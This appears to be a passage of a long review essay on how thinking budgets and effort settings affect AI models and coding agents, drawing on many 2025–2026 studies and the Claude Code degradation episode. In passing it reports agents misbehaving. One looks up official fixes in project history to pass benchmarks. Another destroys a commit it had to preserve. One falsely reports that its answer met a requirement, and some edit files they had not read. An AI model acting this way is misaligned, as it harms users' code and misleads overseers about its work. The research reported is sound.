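If an item is worth $100, for example, a $60 bid with a 50% chance of winning has an expected profit of $20. An $80 bid with an 80% chance of winning has a lower expected profit of $16.

The researchers made each model think for exactly 768 tokens and then choose a letter. They scored the choices on a scale where 0% was the model's own result without thinking and 100% was the result of an exact calculator. With bids based on eBay prices, the small model Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 42% when they asked for a letter while its thinking section was still open. With the same thinking, it scored 84% when they inserted the marker that ends the thinking section before asking.

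The method of asking therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the gap between this model and the calculator. On problems from a simulated advertising market, the same change raised its score from 24% to 81%. In the eBay problems, its written thinking usually contained the right choice. When the thinking named an option, that option was the best one 94% of the time, but the letter the model then gave was correct only 55% of the time. Closing the thinking section added 5 to 14 points for four of the other models and nothing for Qwen3-4B.

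Much of the remaining loss came from the cap. In one run, Qwen3-4B had calculated that option A was the best so far and was working on option E when its tokens ran out. It answered C, the highest bid. Without the cap, it finished the calculation for E and chose A. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 8% after 256 tokens to 50% after 512 and 72% after 768. When it could use up to 4,096 tokens and stop on its own, it matched the calculator. The other four models tested with that allowance recovered 91 to 100% of the gap, as expected if most of the loss was unfinished work.

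Asking for more thorough work could lower the score. An instruction to end by listing the expected profit of every option lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 22 points at 768 tokens. Most of the new errors came from lists that no longer fit under the cap. But the instruction also lowered the score by 14 points when the model could stop by itself within 1,024 tokens, so the forced cutoff was not the only problem.

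For the three Qwen models and a DeepSeek model, 40 to 48% of the wrong answers were the highest bid on the menu, compared with about 18% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. The highest bid is the most likely to win, so a hurried person might choose it without working out the profit. But Khaleti and colleagues do not describe any mention of a limit in the prompt, so a crude-looking choice under a cap is weak evidence that the model was hurrying.

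Granite-8B, the sixth model, is an exception. It usually stopped on its own before 768 tokens, but recovered only 72% of the gap with a cap of 1,024. It often calculated every option correctly and then failed to choose the best one, which a shortage of tokens does not explain.

### What unfinished work cannot explain

Total accuracy cannot show whether an agent is hasty or has only run out of computation. In the invented example, the steady agent finishes 40% of its tasks within 2,000 tokens, gets 90% of those right, and scores 48% overall. Suppose a hasty agent takes shortcuts and finishes 70%, but gets only 75% of those right. With the same 20% accuracy when guessing on the tasks it doesn't finish, it scores 58.5% overall, even though a larger share of its finished work is wrong.

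A fair test would compare errors on tasks that the agent finishes under both the tight limit and the loose one. Comparing all finished tasks would make the tight limit look better than it is, because the agent would finish fewer of the hard tasks under it. If the agent makes more errors on the same tasks under the tight limit, the reason cannot be that the limit stopped it before it finished.

The order in which checks disappear would also be informative. An agent that merely runs out of tokens loses whatever comes last, so it would still read the relevant files before making an edit but might not reach the tests. If it skipped the initial reading, or skipped the tests with plenty of budget left, that would suggest a change in how it works, as would taking shortcuts under an imaginary limit.

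More computation also does not always repair an early mistake. Carlon and colleagues interrupted Qwen runs at a point where the answer was wrong. When the model answered again immediately, it got 20 to 30% right. When it could first continue thinking at length, it got 27 to 38% right but repeated its original wrong answer in 36 to 56% of cases. On some tasks, more thinking even lowers accuracy, which cannot be explained if a limit only takes away useful computation.

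## The view that more thinking is often wasted or harmful

On this view, a model does most of its useful thinking early. After that, extra thinking adds delay and cost, and gives the model more chances to follow irrelevant details, reconsider a right answer, plan instead of acting, or do work nobody asked for. An agent that has fixed a bug in one line gains little from ten more minutes of thought, and might spend them rewriting the whole function. A lower thinking budget would then reduce the risk of such mistakes as well as the cost.

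Suppose a model has an answer that is right with probability a, and then reconsiders it. Let f be the chance that reconsidering fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

If reconsidering corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers (f) and spoils 3% of its right ones (b), it raises accuracy by 6.2 points for a model that starts at 60%, but lowers it by 0.7 points for one that starts at 90%. More thinking is therefore most likely to do harm on tasks that are easy for the model, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

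### Long runs and hard problems

Long runs often fail more than short ones, which seems to support this view, but the hardest problems may simply take the longest.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Longer runs are usually more likely to fail, but when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs tended to be longer. This shows that the overall correlation between length and failure can be misleading. It doesn't prove that length helps, because a stronger agent may both work longer and succeed more often.

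Even comparing several attempts by one model at the same problem doesn't show that longer thinking causes errors. A model that makes a mistake early may run into contradictions and keep thinking to resolve them, in which case the error caused the length. Researchers therefore have to impose different budgets on the same problems and confirm that the model thought more at the larger ones.

They also need repeated runs. If a model has a 70% chance of solving a task at each of two settings, it will pass at the lower one and fail at the higher one 21% of the time by chance.

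### Distraction by irrelevant detail

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) met most of these conditions. Inverse scaling here means that accuracy falls as models think for longer. The study tested nine models, all now old: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then up to five irrelevant statements about things like probabilities, and then a question asking how many fruits it has, to which the answer is always two. In one setup, the researchers assigned each model a thinking budget or effort level and told it to use all its thinking tokens. In the other, they let the model decide how long to think and ranked its five answers to each question from shortest to longest.

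Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no thinking, but fell to between 85 and 90% when it thought longest. The other two Claude models also got worse with more thinking, and all three declined whether they were assigned a budget or chose how long to think. The questions were the same at every budget, so difficulty can't explain the decline. The instruction to use every token can't explain it either, because the Claude models still declined when a different prompt told them they could stop early.

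The most dramatic result is weaker evidence that longer thinking causes errors. When DeepSeek R1 chose its own length, its accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. It showed no such fall under assigned budgets, so its long answers may have been long because it was already getting the problem wrong. The two Qwen models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) did better with an assigned budget than with no thinking, and o3-mini and o3 stayed nearly perfect.

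In their written thinking, the models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them. Familiar puzzles also distracted them. One question was worded like the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle about people in a room, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models recognized the puzzle and tried to solve it. With assigned effort levels, o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant sentences, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognize.

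In a more realistic task, the models predicted the grades of 500 students from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely solved the problem. An agent that can open a file or run a test may have similar protection, since it can check its ideas against the results.

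Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make long thinking fail, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Longer thinking did harm the Claude models on these tasks, but that is little evidence of how often similar problems come up in ordinary work. The 2026 experiments below use newer models but different tasks, so they don't show whether current Claude models are still this easy to distract.

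### Second-guessing a right answer

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 200 logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who stands in which position. With no set reasoning length, all nine models did worse on their longer attempts. In the longest ones, they tried every possible arrangement and kept second-guessing their deductions.

Four of the models got better as their assigned budget grew, and the other five showed no clear trend, so too much thinking probably didn't cause the long attempts to fail. The simplest explanation is that they were long because they had gone wrong. Cutting them short would have saved tokens without producing many more right answers.

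In the next experiment, people chose whether the model would think at length. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed eye charts to four chatbots through their consumer apps. Most charts had 61 letter Es, and the chatbot had to report which way each one pointed.

| Chatbot | Correct in fast mode | Correct in thinking mode |
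|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

The pattern fits the formula above. GPT had almost nothing to gain from thinking and did slightly worse with it, while Grok and Gemini had many errors to fix. GPT's median time per chart also rose from 70 to 104 seconds, although these are stopwatch times that include the operators' handling of the app.

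GPT made 307 more errors in thinking mode over a similar number of charts, but this loss is less certain than it looks. On charts where every E pointed the same way, GPT usually gave every letter the same label, so five completely misread charts would account for the whole difference. Wasif and colleagues suggest that the extra thinking sometimes overturned a correct first judgment, but offer this only as an interpretation. They also did not always record which version of a model they used.

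Agents can also second-guess themselves through their actions, by repeatedly checking finished work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes this kind of unproductive checking. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) counted how often Claude Sonnet 5 checked its work or planned to on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done in a command-line terminal. On tasks the model passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, the average count rose from 6.6 at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest.

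Those extra checks were unnecessary in hindsight, but the comparison excludes any task that the model solved only because of a check, since it would have failed that task at the lower setting. The comparison shows that checking can be wasted, but doesn't show that an agent could have known in advance which checks to skip.

### Planning in place of acting

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as overthinking when, for example, it tries to work out what a test would show when it could run the test. The study covered 3,908 runs by 19 models, including OpenAI's o1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also scored each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without information about whether the fix had worked.

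A run could get a high overthinking score for planning at length while doing little, for issuing several dependent actions without waiting for the results, or for ending the task based on an untested prediction. Only the first fits the everyday meaning of overthinking, since one would expect the other two from a hasty agent.

Models with higher average overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. But smaller models tended to score higher, and they are less capable in general, so this comparison can't show that overthinking caused the failures.

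The o1 results are more useful because they compare one model at two effort settings on the same bugs. At high effort, o1 fixed 29.1% of them, compared with 21.0% at low effort. Its average overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort (2.43 compared with 2.77), so turning the effort down would have been the wrong way to reduce overthinking.

Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 twice at low effort and kept whichever run had the lower score. This raised the share of bugs fixed from 21.0% to 27.3% and cost $800, compared with $1,400 for high effort. Both runs used the same model, effort and bugs, so difficulty alone can't explain why the score helped, but the score may have picked out runs that were going badly for some other reason. It is therefore a good way to choose between two attempts, but weaker evidence that planning caused the failures.

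The harness may have been part of the problem, because an agent that struggles to use its tools has a clear reason to keep thinking instead of acting. When o1 at high effort used its built-in format for requesting tools, it fixed 47.7% of the bugs, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05.

### Enlarging the task

An agent with more room to think may also do more than the task requires. The Opus 5 system card describes over-engineering and needless checking.

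In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a well-controlled test of the effects of extra effort. They asked two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, to write programs that predict or simulate how people play a word game. The 144 runs covered every combination of three effort settings with the tasks, scoring measures and data sets.

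From the lowest setting to the highest, median token use, excluding cached text, rose from 69,600 to 170,500 for Codex and from 29,400 to 91,600 for Claude Code. The typical program grew from 127 lines for Codex and 165 for Claude Code to about 260 for both. Quality seemed to improve on two of the four measures, but no improvement was statistically significant after He and colleagues corrected for running four tests.

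The researchers assigned the effort, so harder tasks can't explain the longer programs. But the experiment had no repeated runs and could easily have missed a modest improvement. The extra code looks mostly unnecessary, but there is no sign that it made the programs worse.

An agent can fail by doing too much. Sun and colleagues found that in one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's version history and removed a commit, or saved change, that it had to preserve. Its lower-effort run passed. There was only one run at each setting, so the difference could easily be chance.

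In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), more effort did not lead GPT-5.4 mini to make more needless edits, which is some evidence against the view that effort generally makes agents enlarge their tasks. When asked to fix bugs that did not exist, the model correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort. This improvement is within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect.

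### When the top setting is not the best

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest early comparison of effort settings. It compares a lower and a higher setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

The abstract's claim that higher effort ended up "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" is too strong, because the 21 runs include ties. Even if none were ties, 36 coin tosses would give 21 or more heads about one time in five. The models were also old (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and OpenAI's o4-mini). For the Claude models, the comparison was between no thinking and a budget of only 4,096 tokens, so it shows that a little thinking did not reliably help those agents but provides almost no evidence about the effect of much more.

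Some of the scores were also wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that on the leaderboard's airline customer-service benchmark, the grader had scored only 51% of one agent's conversations and counted the rest as failures. Grading them all reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among 27 runs. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault, which affects one of the nine benchmarks. Even so, a few errors could change the conclusion drawn from a count of 21 out of 36.

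Tests of newer models more often show a plateau at the highest effort settings than a decline. *FutureSim* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got better at forecasting world events as effort rose to high, but improved no further at xhigh. Claude Fable 5, however, did best at high effort rather than max on Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five new ones, with one run per task at each setting. When the researchers ran agents four times on a different benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The three-task drop is therefore poor evidence that the extra thinking did harm.

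Extra thinking is clearly wasted on tasks a model can solve without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on tasks it solved at every effort setting rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Part of the apparent benefit of high effort also came from looking up the official fix in the project's history, which the model did on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. With that history removed and internet access restricted, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

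When a model can already do a task perfectly, more effort can only add cost. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort settings, but on one task the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The paper warns that such easy tasks can't show whether effort helps on other tasks.

In other tests, more thinking sometimes helps a great deal, even when effort is already high. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), raising Claude Opus 4.7's effort from high to xhigh increased the number of perfect first attempts from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18 and reduced the number of corrections people had to request from 16 to 3. In the harder condition of *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of its five-task episodes at low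 effort and 90% at high.

Low effort does not always save tokens either. In one part of that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort but 9,741 at medium. An agent that thinks too little can fail more often, and the failed attempts can use up the tokens it saved.

### Where the waste is

*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent needs all its thinking. The researchers used Kimi K3, whose full thinking is visible. At each step, another model marked passages that only repeated earlier information or added padding. The researchers deleted those passages, and Kimi K3 then chose its action from what was left.

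| Thinking deleted | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Solved on MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the thinking) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Removing two-fifths of the thinking caused no loss on the software bugs, though it may have caused a small one on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many unfamiliar tools. Difficulty can't explain the result, since the tasks were the same in every row. But Kimi K3 had already generated the passages before the researchers deleted them. It did not need to reread them to act, but writing them may still have helped it reach the thoughts that remained.

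The same team varied Kimi K3's effort across four benchmarks. The success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but did not measurably improve further at max. Of the extra tokens used at max, 81% went to tasks whose outcome did not change, and 12% went to tasks that had failed at high effort but succeeded at max.

A tighter limit might not remove the waste. On most of the benchmarks, the wasted share of Kimi K3's thinking was highest early in a run and lower toward the end. A hard cap keeps the repetitive opening and cuts off the more useful thinking that follows, which is the opposite of what Zeng, Lu and colleagues did with their deletions.

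## Do agents stop checking their work when thinking is cut?

Controlled experiments have found mixed evidence on whether agents stop checking their work when thinking is cut. In the spring of 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless, editing files it had not read and stopping before the work was done. Reduced thinking may have caused this, since Anthropic had recently lowered the tool's default effort, but several other things changed in the same weeks.

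### What Anthropic changed

On April 23, Anthropic published an explanation that traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier thinking | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Cap on words between tool calls | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

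Only the first change was meant to reduce how much the model thought. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results than high effort but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default.

The second change was meant to delete old thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. The agent still had a record of its edits and tool results, but not of its reasons for them. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

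The third change told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in its final reply unless the task needed more detail. These limits applied to visible text, not thinking, but one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline for several reasons. Each change reached different users at a different time, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. It also passed human and automated code reviews. The word cap passed weeks of testing, and the 3% drop appeared only when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that the complaints had real causes in the harness,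 not the models.

Anthropic's explanation has no figures on how often Claude Code read files or ran tests. Those on reading come from one user's logs.

### What the logs recorded

Stella Laurenzo filed her complaint on Claude Code's public issue page on April 2, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The analysis behind it covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. Ben Vanik published that analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, under the username benvanik (2026).

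| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

In the first period, the agent usually read the file it was going to change, then related files and tests, and searched for other uses of the same code. By March, it often read only the file it was changing, or nothing. It inserted some edits between a comment and the function the comment described. Whole-file rewrites rose from 4.9% of its changes in the first period to 10.0% in March.

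Over the same months, the estimated length of a typical thinking block fell from about 2,200 characters to 600. This resembles the way people rush under a deadline.

### Other explanations for the logs

The timing counts strongly against the idea that the lower default caused the decline. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic changed the default. The bug came even later, when the ratio was already about 2.

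Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) pointed to an earlier change. On February 9, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think. The new model and the new way of allocating thinking both arrived at about the time the decline began, and either could have changed how the agent worked.

Even that may not explain these logs. A user called noxa, who claimed in the same discussion to have written the analysis, said the sessions ran at max effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings applied throughout, neither change of default should have affected the sessions. Noxa suspected that Anthropic was secretly rationing thinking for subscribers. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose, and the logs aren't enough to tell who is right.

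The work also changed. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In March, the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and helper agents made 26% of the requests. If a helper read a file and the main agent then edited it, the analysis may have counted the file as unread. New projects might also need more writing and less reading than old ones.

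The early figures rest on much less data than the later ones. The 72 edits to unread files in the first period were 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 for March 8 to 23 by the same calculation. Most of the January logs were gone, so there was no baseline from a longer period to show how much the ratio normally varied.

The thinking estimates are also indirect, because they are based on the length of a coded signature attached to each block of thinking. In 7,146 blocks where both the signature and the text were available, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By March 12, Claude Code was hiding all the text, so nobody could check whether the relationship still held. Cherny said hiding the text affected only the display. The estimates for February are more reliable because the text was still visible then.

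Claude Opus 4.6, the model the complaint is about, wrote the analysis, and some of the numbers in it are inconsistent. It reports that a script caught the agent trying to stop early or making excuses 173 times in March, but the categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176. It also treats the absence of such cases before March 8 as evidence that the agent got worse, although the user wrote the script in response to incidents that had already happened.

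The logs also have no comparison group, since nobody ran the same tasks at the old settings during the same weeks. They are good evidence that the agent read less before editing in this user's projects, but weak evidence that less thinking caused this.

### Mistakes on turns without thinking

Cherny also examined five sessions from a different user, all at high effort. On some turns where the agent did no thinking, it invented facts, including a version number for the payment service Stripe and a list of software packages. It was right on the turns where it thought at length.

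This evidence is more direct than the logs because it compares turns within the same sessions. It also shows that high effort doesn't guarantee thinking when the agent needs it. An agent can look up a version number with a single command, so these mistakes plausibly happened because the agent never considered whether it knew the answer and therefore didn't check.

But the user had sent in these sessions because they went wrong. Cherny did not report how many turns without thinking were correct, and most short, routine ones may well have been. The user then turned adaptive thinking off, as Cherny suggested, and soon reported similar mistakes.

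### Counting checks at different effort levels

Controlled experiments can avoid most of these problems by giving the same model the same tasks at several settings. The experiment closest to the Claude Code episode is in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), which analyzed 880 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The agent attempted 110 programming tasks twice at each of four effort levels, and a program sorted its actions into types. The table gives averages per run for three of the levels.

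| Action | Low | Medium | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Searching and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Editing files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Running tests | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Runs that reviewed the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

Searching, reading and testing together made up about 60% of the agent's actions at both low and xhigh effort. This is evidence against low effort making the agent hasty, because a hasty agent should spend a smaller share of its actions on checks. The agent also ran almost as many tests at low effort as at xhigh, but this estimate is imprecise. The true difference could be anywhere from 1.8 fewer tests at xhigh to 2.3 more.

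By contrast, the agent usually reviewed its changes after the last edit at xhigh, but rarely did at low effort. Because this review comes last, the agent may be working in much the same way and stopping sooner. It could also have learned to skip a step that seldom finds anything. The counts don't show how many mistakes the extra reviews caught.

These results also suggest that the lower default contributed little to the fall in files read per edit in Vanik's logs. The shares that Badertdinov and Golubev report imply that Opus 4.8 read about 1.40 files per edit at high effort and 1.35 at medium, a drop of about 3%. Even going from xhigh to low reduced the ratio only from about 1.6 to 1.2. In the logs, it fell by 70%. Opus 4.6 may have been more sensitive to effort, and the user's projects were larger than these tasks, but the gap is very wide.

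Dropping the final review when thinking is cut may be specific to Claude. When GPT-5.5 went from medium to xhigh effort in a different harness, its total actions rose from 24.2 to 43.4, but the share spent reviewing its changes stayed between 8 and 9%.

Sun and colleagues looked for signs of checking in both what agents wrote and what they did. On a set of programming tasks with the official fixes removed, all eight models checked or planned to check their work more often at their highest effort than at their lowest. This was true of tasks they passed at both levels and of tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's checks nearly doubled on tasks it passed at both levels but rose only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

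More checking can also give false reassurance. In one task about designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run checked its answer against a numerical requirement and reported that it met it, but the grader found that it did not. The low-effort run passed. There was only one run at each level, so the difference may be chance.

### When thinking disappears altogether

Agents can take more steps and write more outside their thinking when thinking is turned off. Sun and colleagues looked at Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, and found that the agent called the model 21.5 times per task with thinking off and 5.4 times at low effort. Zeng, Lu and colleagues found that turning off Kimi K3's thinking on two benchmarks increased the tokens it used for replies and tool calls about twelvefold compared with low effort. If the agents were just rushing, they should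 take fewer steps, so these results suggest that they replace some of the missing thinking with trial and error.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles the bug in Claude Code. They stopped Kimi K3 partway through a task, deleted its thinking from all earlier turns, and had it choose its next action 16 times. They then compared these choices with 16 it made when the thinking was intact. Deleting the thinking made a statistically significant difference to the choice of action on 25.0% of turns in SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% in MCP-Atlas, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

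A changed action isn't necessarily a worse one, but the result makes the users' complaints about odd tool choices plausible. It also separates losing earlier reasoning from thinking less on the current turn, two problems that look alike from outside. An agent that has lost its earlier reasons may skip a check it had planned, even if it thinks as much as ever.

### Effort with and without tests

If low effort does harm because the agent checks its work less, then giving it an easy way to check should reduce the harm. Two small experiments provide evidence on this.

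In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Achint Mehta had agents repeatedly build the same web application from one specification. With Opus 4.7, perfect first attempts rose from 5 of 18 at high effort to 16 of 18 at xhigh. These figures combine three conditions: no additions, a browser tool for testing the finished pages, and a long prompt about visual design. Mehta left out a fourth condition with a shorter design prompt, in which 1 of 6 attempts was perfect at each effort level. Including it brings the totals to 6 of 24 and 17 of 24, which is still a large difference.

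The browser tool helped much less than higher effort. At high effort, 3 of 6 attempts were perfect with the tool and 2 of 6 without it, but the tool raised the median cost by 42%. The agents used the tool every time they had it, but more than half of all first-attempt failures came from installing or packaging the application, which the agents could not detect by looking at the finished pages.

It is less clear why higher effort helped. With no additions, all six attempts at xhigh were perfect, but the agent generated no more text than at high effort (a median of 45,000 tokens compared with 46,000). It may have used its tokens better. The scores measure the finished software, so they can't show whether the agent checked its work more. The experiment also had only one task and one grader, whose computer may have differed from the one where the agent tested its work.

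The software company Latitude ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels, with and without access to tests. With tests, the agent fixed all six bugs in all three attempts at every level. Raising effort from low to max only increased the median time per fix, from 22 to 50 seconds, and the price, from $0.13 to $0.24. Latitude then removed the tests, told the agent to change as little as possible, and had it try one bug 13 times at each level.

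| Effort | Fixed without tests |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 13 |
| Medium | 0 of 13 |
| High | 1 of 13 |
| Xhigh | 3 of 13 |
| Max | 8 of 13 |

This trend is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what Latitude had predicted in writing beforehand. But Latitude chose this bug because it was the only one in the set on which models had ever performed differently. For the others, effort might make no difference even without tests. The result shows that tests can make up for low effort on one bug, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

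The bug made a handler run twice instead of once, and the correct fix was five lines in one file. In the failing runs, the agent described the cause correctly, so the failures weren't simple carelessness, but it then rewrote a second file and changed something that other code relied on. In the successful runs at max, the agent reread the first file and left the second alone. Rereading is a form of checking, so more thinking seems to have partly substituted for a test. With a test, the agent could make the same mistake, see it and fix it with little extra work.

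Users can also use test results to decide when to pay for more thinking. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort, then repeated it at the highest only if it failed an external check. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 88.6% of tasks with this method, compared with 83.0% at the highest effort throughout, and cost 17.4% less. The comparison favors the two-step method because it allows a second attempt and uses the benchmark's own grader, a more reliable check than most users have, to decide when to make one.

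### When a check is worth its tokens

An agent is sometimes right to skip a check. Checking can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and it uses tokens that could have gone into the answer itself. A check is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy more than using those tokens elsewhere would.

In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) looked for the budget at which planning and checking become worthwhile. They tested two systems, both using GPT-5.4 mini, on 1,000 questions that required calculations from financial reports. One system retrieved evidence and answered in a single call to the model. The other planned what to look up, retrieved evidence, drafted an answer, and checked its sources and arithmetic. Both had to stay within a hard token limit, which counted each input token as about a sixth of an output token to reflect their prices.

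| Token budget | Single call | Planning and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the second system used so much on its planning call that it almost never drafted an answer. By 1,500 tokens, it had room for both and performed best. An agent with 1,000 tokens should therefore skip the planning call.

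The crossover is weaker evidence about checking than it seems. The checker was an ordinary program, so it used none of the model's tokens. At 1,500 tokens, the system could draft only one answer and make no repairs, so the checker could reject a wrong answer but not get a better one. The lead at that budget must have come from something else, probably better evidence found through planning. Checking could raise accuracy only from 3,000 tokens, the smallest budget that allowed a second draft and a repair. Even then, the lead stayed between 3 and 5 points, so the checks may have added little.

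The exact figures are specific to this system. A shorter planning prompt would lower the crossover, and a coding agent that has to read several files would need far more than 1,500 tokens before it could check anything.

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared checking an answer with making a longer first attempt, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 500 mathematics problems. To check an answer, the model ran at least two tests, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and changed it only if a test failed. In a selective version, a second small model predicted which answers a check was likely to correct.

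| Method | Correct | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| The same, then check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| The same, then check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

The token counts include the question and any extra call needed to get a final answer, so the first figure is above its limit. Checking every answer raised accuracy by 16.5 points and used about 3,800 extra tokens per problem. Doubling the limit on the first attempt raised it by 17 points and used about 800 extra tokens. Letting the model finish its first attempt gave most of the apparent benefit of checking with fewer tokens.

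On easier arithmetic problems, the 4,096-token limit cut off 38 of the 1,319 attempts. Checking raised accuracy on those 38 from 15.8% to 52.6%, because it gave the model another chance to finish. On the attempts that had finished normally, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%.

Checking did more harm on common-sense questions, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. Based on Dip and colleagues' figures, it corrected about 7.5% of the wrong answers and made about 7.8% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy fell because there were about three times as many right answers as wrong ones before checking.

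In all these cases, the model checked itself by thinking again, without new information. Running a test adds information because it shows what the code actually does. An agent short of tokens therefore has more reason to skip a second round of thinking than to skip a test that takes one command.

Even external checks can be too frequent. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a separate verifier chose among three possible actions at each step a coding agent took. This raised the share of tasks solved only from 75.5% to 76.2% and more than doubled the cost. When the agent could instead call the verifier as a tool, the share fell to 70.2%, apparently because the agent had to interrupt its work to prepare alternatives for the verifier.

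### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments shows whether agents at low effort skip checks that would have caught a mistake or mainly skip checks that would have found nothing. Researchers could test this with about 200 programming tasks in which they know what each check would reveal. In some, the obvious edit would break code in a second file, so reading that file first would prevent the mistake. In others, only a test run or a final review would reveal the problem. A matching set of tasks would look the same but have no hidden problem.

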